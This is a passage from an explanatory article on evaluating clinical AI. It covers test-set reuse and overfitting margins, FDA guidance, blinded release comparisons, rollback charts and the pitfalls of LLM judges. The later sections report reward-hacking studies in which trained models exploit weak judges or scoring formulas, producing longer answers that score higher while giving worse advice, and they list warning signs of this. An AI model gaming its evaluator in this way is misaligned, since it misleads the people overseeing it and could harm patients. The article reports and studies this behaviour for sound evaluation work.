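| Ordinary 5% significance test for each candidate | 6.45 / 7.23 | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 |
| 5% budget split evenly over all possible comparisons | 2.35 / 6.90 | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 |
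| REUSE | 7.02 / 7.19 | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 |

REUSE adopted no false improvements, while with 2,000 cases, almost one in five of the changes adopted by always taking the highest scorer were false improvements. But that simple rule produced equally good final classifiers, and its test scores overstated the total improvement by less than half a point. REUSE is therefore most useful when each change of classifier is costly or risky in itself, for example because a hospital has to retrain staff.

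The even split also avoided every false improvement, although it makes no allowance for adaptive histories. These experiments therefore don't show that the more complicated budget is necessary in practice, although the theory requires it for a guarantee against every possible strategy. The formula also doesn't explain why REUSE made so much more progress than the even split with 2,000 cases, because with eight candidates in each round, REUSE's test is already stricter than the even split's after one adoption. Sun and colleagues also allow developers to pick a single candidate using development data before the software uses the evaluation set. This sets $K$ to 1 and makes the test much easier to pass, which may account for some of the difference.

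### How many looks can 1,000 films support?

The same formulas give a rough answer for the hospital. The table assumes 12 versions, 95% confidence and overall accuracy as the measure. The middle column gives the guaranteed margin of error with 1,000 films in total, and the last column the number of films needed for a margin of five points.

| What developers learn | Margin with 1,000 films | Films for a five-point margin |
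|---|---|---|
| One score, for the final version only | 4.3 points | 740 |
| Every score, but only after all 12 versions are final | 5.6 | 1,230 |
| Whether each version is the best so far, with at most five improvements | 7.4 | 2,220 |
| One of five signals for each version | 10.8 | 4,650 |
| An exact score for each version, from a fresh set each time | 19 | 14,800 |
| An exact score for each version, always from the same set | 20 | 22,800 |

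These are worst-case margins, and an ordinary team's actual error is likely to be much smaller, as the Kaggle competitions suggest. The table is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how far off a score will be.

Checking test results less often can be as effective as using special software. If the team sees an exact score once a quarter instead of once a month, the guaranteed margin falls from 20 points to 11, about the same as with monthly signals from ease.ml/meter. The team can use the validation set in the months between. But a mistake may go unnoticed for longer, especially if the validation set contains the same misleading pattern as the training data.

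Rationing access to the test set doesn't solve the problem of rare cases. The set has only 20 pneumothoraces without a drain, so even if the team checks the detection rate for this group just once, the guaranteed margin of error is 30 percentage points. To reduce it to five points, the team would need about 740 such cases. Because these cases make up 2% of the hospital's films, a random sample would have to include about 37,000 films. It would be far less work to search the records for patients who were diagnosed with a pneumothorax before they got a drain.

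### When an expert reads the test cases

None of these guarantees covers the monthly meeting. They depend on counting the possible messages developers could receive, and they hold because that number is small. A radiologist who reads the misclassified films sees the images, the labels and the classifier's mistakes together. The radiologist might remark that "these are mostly portable films", but could have remarked on any of a great many other features.

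A radiologist who has noticed something on the test films may also draw on it in every later suggestion, even if the practitioner never opens the test set again. Sun and colleagues assume that test data influence development only through the adoption decisions, but one conversation about a test film breaks that assumption. In ease.ml/meter's terms, the hospital's radiologists would be labellers when they check the test labels and developers when they suggest fixes.

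The team could restore a guarantee by restricting what the radiologists may say. Suppose the team lists 20 possible fixes before anyone opens the films, and each month the radiologists may only choose one of them. The union bound can then cover all the resulting histories, with a margin of about 14 points for 12 versions on 1,000 films. But the radiologists could not report anything else they noticed. In the 2019 study, the radiologist who made the discovery about drains was free to look for anything.

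It's usually better to let experts read films outside the test set. They can freely go through errors on the validation set or a retired test set, while somebody else labels the sealed test films. The hospital then needs two separate groups of radiologists. If it has only three radiologists, one could label the sealed films and two could advise on fixes, but nobody would check the labels. Radiologists from another hospital could do the labelling, if the two hospitals can share films.

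### Logs and rotation

A team needs a log of every look at a test set to tell how heavily it has used the set, although the log doesn't reduce overfitting. Each entry should record who looked, which version they tested, what they saw and what they decided afterwards. The log should also include abandoned versions, any individual films that somebody opened, and all the fixes people considered while looking at results, not only the one they tried. The team can then use the log to decide when to retire the test set, provided that people also record their informal looks.

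The hospital could rotate its test cases by dividing its 1,000 films into four sets of 250 and opening one each quarter. The guaranteed margin for all four scores would be about 10 points, slightly better than the 11 points for four looks at the full set. But the ordinary standard error at 90% accuracy would double from about one point to two, and each set would contain only about five pneumothoraces without a drain. For a small hospital, rotating a fixed collection therefore barely improves the guaranteed margin and makes each score less precise.

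Adding newly collected films is better than dividing up old ones, because the team can also check whether the classifier still works on current patients. The team should also score the previous version on the new films. New test data can easily be harder than the old, as the rebuilt ImageNet set was, and without this comparison the team might mistake a harder set for a worse model.

### What the US regulator advises

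Companies that make AI medical devices also want to reuse test data when they update a device, because, as FDA acknowledges, good medical datasets are hard and expensive to collect. FDA warns that reuse can lead to overfitting and says that methods for safe reuse are needed. Such methods are especially relevant to predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes changes to a device in advance so that it can make them while the device is on the market.

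According to Innolitics, a consultancy, FDA lets companies reuse test data if they do so carefully, and it may ask what procedures they had in place to prevent overfitting. Medtech Insight's *US FDA explains clinical study, pre-market requirements for computer-assisted detection devices* reports that the agency revised its guidelines on software that helps detect abnormalities in radiology images partly to clarify its expectations for test data reuse.

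The law firm King & Spalding quotes FDA's 2024 guidance on change control plans, which defines test data partly as data "never shown to the algorithm during training". The invented hospital's practice would meet that condition, because the team shows its test films to radiologists but never to the training program. Controls on people's access, which the 2025 draft guidance also covers, are therefore important too. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* recommends sequestering test data, with a process to prevent unauthorised access.

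Innolitics, a consultancy, writes that at many start-ups, engineers can open the test data directly and nobody records when or why they evaluate a model. In the worst case, the FDA may ask such a company to collect a new test set, which Innolitics says would cost many teams between \$100,000 and \$500,000.

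## Testing an updated model with experts and AI judges before release

Lastly, the hospital team decides whether to replace the current classifier with the new one. In *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2022) advise developers to use the held-out test set for this comparison only after scores on the development data have stopped improving.

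Abou Mrad and colleagues, a group led from Johns Hopkins University, recommend how to run such a comparison for clinical AI. At the hospital, it could go like this:

1. The team freezes the candidate, including its alarm threshold and the software that prepares the films.
2. The team writes down what the new version must achieve and which harms would rule it out.
3. Somebody outside the team opens the sealed films and runs both versions on them.
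4. Radiologists who took no part in development judge the films without knowing what either version answered.
5. The outsider checks harms and important groups of patients separately from the overall result.
6. Before release, the hospital fixes the conditions under which it will go back to the old version.

A team has to set its criteria before it sees the results, because otherwise it can usually find some measure on which the new version won by luck.

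The amount of evidence should depend on the possible harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases, followed by a monitored rollout, for a narrow and low-risk change. They want a prospective study in the clinic for a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse.

### How many films the comparison needs

As in Sun and colleagues' coin-toss test, only the films that exactly one version gets right can show which is better. Give each film a score of +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. If the versions differ on a share $q$ of films and the real gain in accuracy is $g$, these scores have a mean of $g$ and a variance of $q - g^2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the team needs

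$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - g^2)}{g^2}.$$

If the versions differ on 10% of films and the new one is three percentage points more accurate, $n$ is about 860. The team can then expect about 56 films that only the new version gets right and about 30 that only the old one does. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, applies the same coin-toss reasoning to this split. Testing the versions on separate samples would take about 1,350 films for each if accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

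But overall accuracy is a poor main criterion for this hospital. Of the classifier's 100 errors on the original 1,000 films, 82 were false alarms and 18 were missed pneumothoraces. A new version that found all ten missed cases without a drain would be one point more accurate, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 7,800 films if the versions still differ on 10% of them. The team should therefore set a separate criterion for patients without drains. If the new version detects 70% of their pneumothoraces instead of 50%, and the versions differ on 30% of them, the formula gives a sample of about 50 patients. The hospital can find these patients by searching its records, but must report them separately from the random sample.

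Harms need a different criterion, because failing to find a significant increase in false alarms doesn't show that there was none. The team should decide how large an increase it could tolerate and require the whole confidence interval to lie below that. A sample of 860 films contains about 774 without a pneumothorax. If the versions differ on 9% of these, the 95% interval extends about two percentage points either side of the observed change. The observed increase must therefore be below about one point to rule out an increase of three points.

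The pairing also saves expert time. When both versions give the same answer on a film, its label can't affect which version scores higher, so the comparison needs careful labels only for the 86 or so films, out of 860, on which the versions disagree. The radiologists should get these mixed with a random selection of the others, without knowing which are which. The extra films show how often both versions make the same mistake, which doesn't affect the comparison but still matters to patients.

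### Failed tests and rollback

If the new version fails, it is safest for the team to learn only that it failed. The team can then look for the cause in the training and validation data, or collect new films of the kind it suspects caused the failure.

Suppose the protocol allows three attempts and reports only "pass" or "fail". Developers who reach the third attempt have always received two "fail" messages, so it is enough to divide the 5% error rate among the attempts. That raises the required sample from about 860 films to 1,150. Telling developers which of three criteria a version failed would help them more, but each version can fail in seven ways, so there are 49 possible third versions. Covering all of them takes about 2,150 films. After the last attempt, the team retires the set.

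To decide when to roll back the new version, the hospital needs a rule that responds to a run of bad results without overreacting to one, such as a cumulative-sum chart. Suppose the new version is expected to miss 30% of pneumothoraces without a drain, and the hospital would withdraw it if the rate were really 50%. The chart's total starts at zero, rises by 0.51 for each miss, falls by 0.34 for each case found, and never goes below zero. (These changes are the natural logarithms of 0.5/0.3 and 0.5/0.7.) If the hospital withdraws the version when the total reaches 2.5, five misses in a row are enough. With a lower limit, the hospital would catch a bad version sooner but withdraw more good ones. The chart works only if the hospital finds out about missed cases some other way, for example from later scans.

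### Why AI models now grade other AI models

Developers can check a classifier's answer against a label, but a paragraph of medical advice has no single correct version, so somebody has to read it. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one vendor whose AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, handles more than a million encounters a week. Clinicians can't check that many notes, so developers use AI judges, which clinicians calibrate on far fewer cases.

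Some AI judges agree closely with doctors. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge categorised 1,285 answers to surgical patients' questions and chose the same category as Mayo Clinic physicians 93.1% of the time. But high agreement can hide serious failures when unsafe answers are rare. If clinicians rate five of 100 answers unsafe, a judge that passes every answer still agrees with them on 95. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the researchers asked for a pass or fail instead, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that the physicians had rated unsafe.

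A judge's results also depend heavily on its instructions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had AI models search for errors in 565 notes written by three commercial scribes. They then had the same model review 1,295 of the suspected errors under two different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, and 79.0% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 27.8% under the first instruction and 96.5% under the second.

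Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate. In blind checks, two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that the strict review panel had confirmed. They also judged all 13 of the rejected suspicions they saw to be real errors, although these came from the ones the panel had rated important. The strict standard therefore seems to produce few false findings but miss real errors. A team that reworded its judge's instruction between two tests could get very different results for an unchanged scribe. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise locking the judge's model version, prompts, criteria and settings before testing, and treating any vendor update as a new judge.

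AI judges are particularly bad at noticing missing facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on accurate notes and on copies with a single fact removed, added or altered. Eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the original 79–94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50–63% when one was removed, where guessing would give 50%. A missing fact leaves no text for the judge to examine. Making the judge list the transcript's facts and look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones.

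AI judges do not always err in the same direction, so a team cannot apply the same correction every time. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice, both AI judges rated answers as safer than the human experts did. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges was stricter than clinicians, by almost a full point on the clinical safety scale.

Using several AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used three to classify conversations in which simulated patients pressed an AI system for inappropriate care. One physician decided that the system had avoided the issue in 5.3% of the conversations, and another decided that it had in 10.5%. One of the three judges found this in 7.4%, but the other two never did, so the rate by majority vote was zero.

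### When the judge's scores guide development

The errors a judge misses do more harm when a team uses its scores to choose between versions. Suppose a judge catches 80% of added errors and 10% of omissions. With one prompt, a scribe makes 10 errors of each kind per 100 notes. With a second prompt, it writes shorter notes with 4 added errors and 20 omissions. The judge reports 9 errors for the first prompt and about 5 for the second, so the team picks the second, even though it produces 24 errors and the first produces 20. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge used this way has become part of the treatment it was supposed to measure.

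*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* reports that replacing a panel of experts with one AI judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one AI judge found that a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, while a judge from another model family put the reduction at 13.1. The prompt also lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Two clinicians then reviewed answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with the second judge on all 46 usable answers that the first had called unsafe and the second safe.

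Training gives a model many more opportunities to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using a weak judge to decide which written criteria each answer met. Three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. Early in training, they unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. When training with a more accurate judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

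Even an accurate judge can reward the wrong thing if the scoring formula is bad. The usual formula is a weighted average,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that leaves out "call an ambulance" can still score 0.9.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model that researchers trained on this kind of score. Its coverage, the share of points it earned on detailed checklists for medical questions, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which asked whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long, and in one of them the advice to call emergency services came only after 2,165 characters. Experiments on the untrained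 model's answers help explain these changes. Mentioning one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

An AI model scored both measures, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But two judges that saw no criteria also preferred the untrained model's answers. The researchers then grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria and avoided a specified failure. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still well below the untrained model's.

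Better judges and formulas are therefore useful, but neither replaces a release test. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that a judge that guided a change should never be the only evidence that the change worked. To test a scribe, clinicians would compare notes from the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which version wrote each note or how the judge scored it. Where doctors' judgement is central and the risk is high, they would keep any model trained on judges' scores investigational until an independent prospective study supports its use.

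### Letting people and judges label independently

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta combines human reviewers with AI judges to evaluate AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. A person and the judge first label each sampled conversation separately, so that the judge's answer can't anchor the person's. If they agree, their label stands; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. More senior reviewers audit a sample of these decisions. Meta uses the results to update the reference cases on which it tests both its reviewers and new versions of the judge. A disagreement can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge.

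Luo and Gao measure the judge by its net detection rate, the share of real problems it flags minus the share of problem-free conversations it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0. If the rate is 0.55 and stays constant, a real 10-point drop in problems will appear as only 5.5 points.

At the first audit, the judge's net detection rate for failures caused by the agent itself was −0.022, which is no better than guessing. The judge had been in use for more than a year, and measurements of its separate components had looked acceptable. By the final reported audit, the rate had risen to 0.550, and the rate for failures caused by missing business information had risen from 0.299 to 0.686.

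Human reviewers and the AI judge together also did better than either alone. In deciding whether one agent had completed the customer's task, the combined process was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the judge and 67.9% for the reviewers. For a second agent, the figures were 81.7% for the combined process and 75.0% for each alone.

These results come from one company and have no confidence intervals or control group. The guidelines, judges and reviewers also all changed during the same months. In one agent's continuous record, ten weeks with little change followed the improvement. Still, the first audit alone is a good reason to check a judge against independent human labels.

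One weakness of the design is that nobody looks at a note again once the judge and the reviewer agree on it. Suppose a judge misses 90% of dropped safety instructions and a hurried reviewer misses half. If their misses are independent, both will pass 45% of the notes with a dropped instruction. The share will be higher if both tend to miss the same ones. Random checks of agreements are therefore as necessary here as in the hospital's reviews. Abou Mrad and colleagues want the auditors to work without seeing the judge's verdict. Even if the auditors find no mistakes in 150 agreements, an error rate of 2% is still plausible.

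### Disagreement, cost and delay

Experts often disagree with one another, which makes it hard to say what a judge or a new version should be compared with. The three experts in *IndoNutriQA* gave the same set of answers average safety scores of 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66 out of 5. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.16. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patients into three levels of heart risk, and their agreement with the consensus reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Experts agree well on other questions. In *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians labelled AI answers to people planning to treat themselves. They gave the same label to 92.2% of 1,200 answers, and most of their disagreements involved the middle category between safe and unsafe.

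Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish between disagreements in which somebody is wrong and those in which both views are defensible. If experts disagree about whether a note contains the emergency instruction, they can discuss the case and settle on a label. Whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of opinion, so the report should show the range of opinions instead of averaging them.

A paired comparison makes differences in strictness between experts much less harmful, because each expert judges both versions. If the most lenient nutrition expert had rated only the new version of a system and the strictest only the old one, the new version would have appeared 1.72 points better even if it were no better.

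Plain mistakes in the labels do more harm. If 10% of the labels are wrong on the films where the hospital's two versions differ, a real gain of three points will appear as 2.4 on average, and the team will need about 1,350 films instead of 860. It is probably cheaper to have a second and third radiologist check the 86 or so films where the versions differ than to collect and seal almost 500 more.

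Occasionally a reviewer's labels are unusable. In the study of prompts and overconfidence, one physician called 87.8% of answers unsafe in one set and 5.8% in another, and gave almost identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers. The researchers excluded that physician's labels from the first set. A team should write its criteria for excluding labels into the release protocol in advance, or it could be tempted to exclude reviewers who disliked the new version.

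Sealed cases and blind review require time and money. At two minutes a film, one radiologist would need almost 29 hours to label all 860 films, but less than six to label the 86 disputed films and 86 others. Checking long clinical notes against transcripts takes far longer. A sensible compromise is to have AI judges score the many versions a team tries during development, and save the experts for the one it wants to release. The version the AI judges favour may still be a bad one, but expert review gives the team a chance to find out before patients are affected.

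### Signs of trouble

Some warning signs appear during training, before the release test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends regularly scoring the model during training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. In one training run, the judge eventually gave full marks to all eight answers on 41.2% of questions, so its scores could no longer separate those answers.

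Most of the signs below also have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to investigate, not proof that something is wrong.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in review meetings rise but sealed scores don't | The team has overfitted the cases it reviews | Repeat the comparison on new development cases |
| The training judge's scores rise faster than a stronger judge's | The model exploits the training judge's mistakes | Have clinicians read answers on which the judges differ |
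| Answers get much longer, or assert their own correctness | The judge rewards extra material or confident claims | Compare old and new answers blind, without a checklist |
| Nearly every answer gets full marks | The criteria have become too easy | Test the judge on answers with known errors |
| Human reviewers almost stop disagreeing with the judge | Reviewers can see its answers, or have stopped looking carefully | Confirm that first labels are independent, and audit agreements |
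| The judge's scores stay level while clinicians find more errors | The judge, the system or the patients have changed | Rescore old reference cases and review new ones |
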